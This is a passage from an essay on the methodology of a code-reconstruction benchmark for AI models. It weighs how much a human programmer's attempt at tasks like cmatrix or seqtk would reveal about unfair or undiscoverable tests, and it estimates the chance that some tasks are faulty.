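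If that person had passed every test on cmatrix, the builders could have shown at release that a person could solve at least one task without the source code. They would not have needed to wait for GPT-5.5, and readers would have had less reason to worry about memorization. The result would also have shown that tests written with sight of the source code can be fair, though not what share of programmers could pass them, and it would have provided almost no evidence about FFmpeg.

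An attempt at seqtk might have been more useful, even if it failed, because the details would have been more informative than the score. If the programmer had rebuilt every function in the documentation and failed only the tests for `hrum` and `kfreq`, the cause would have been obvious, and the builders could have documented the two functions or dropped the tests before release. If the programmer had found both subcommands in the help text, the critics' main example would have been wrong.

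The result would have settled much less if the programmer had failed many unrelated tests. The builders would then have had to trace each failed test back to something the programmer could have read or observed, as with the near-misses in the invented session.

A single attempt also can't rule out faults in the rest of the benchmark. If 10% of the tasks contained a requirement that nobody could reasonably discover, one randomly chosen task would have a 10% chance of being faulty. If the 28 easy tasks had the same fault rate, there would be about a 95% chance (1 − 0.9^28) that at least one of them was faulty, so attempting them all would probably include a faulty task. Larger programs have more functions to document and test, so their fault rate could be higher, and people are least likely to have time to rebuild them.
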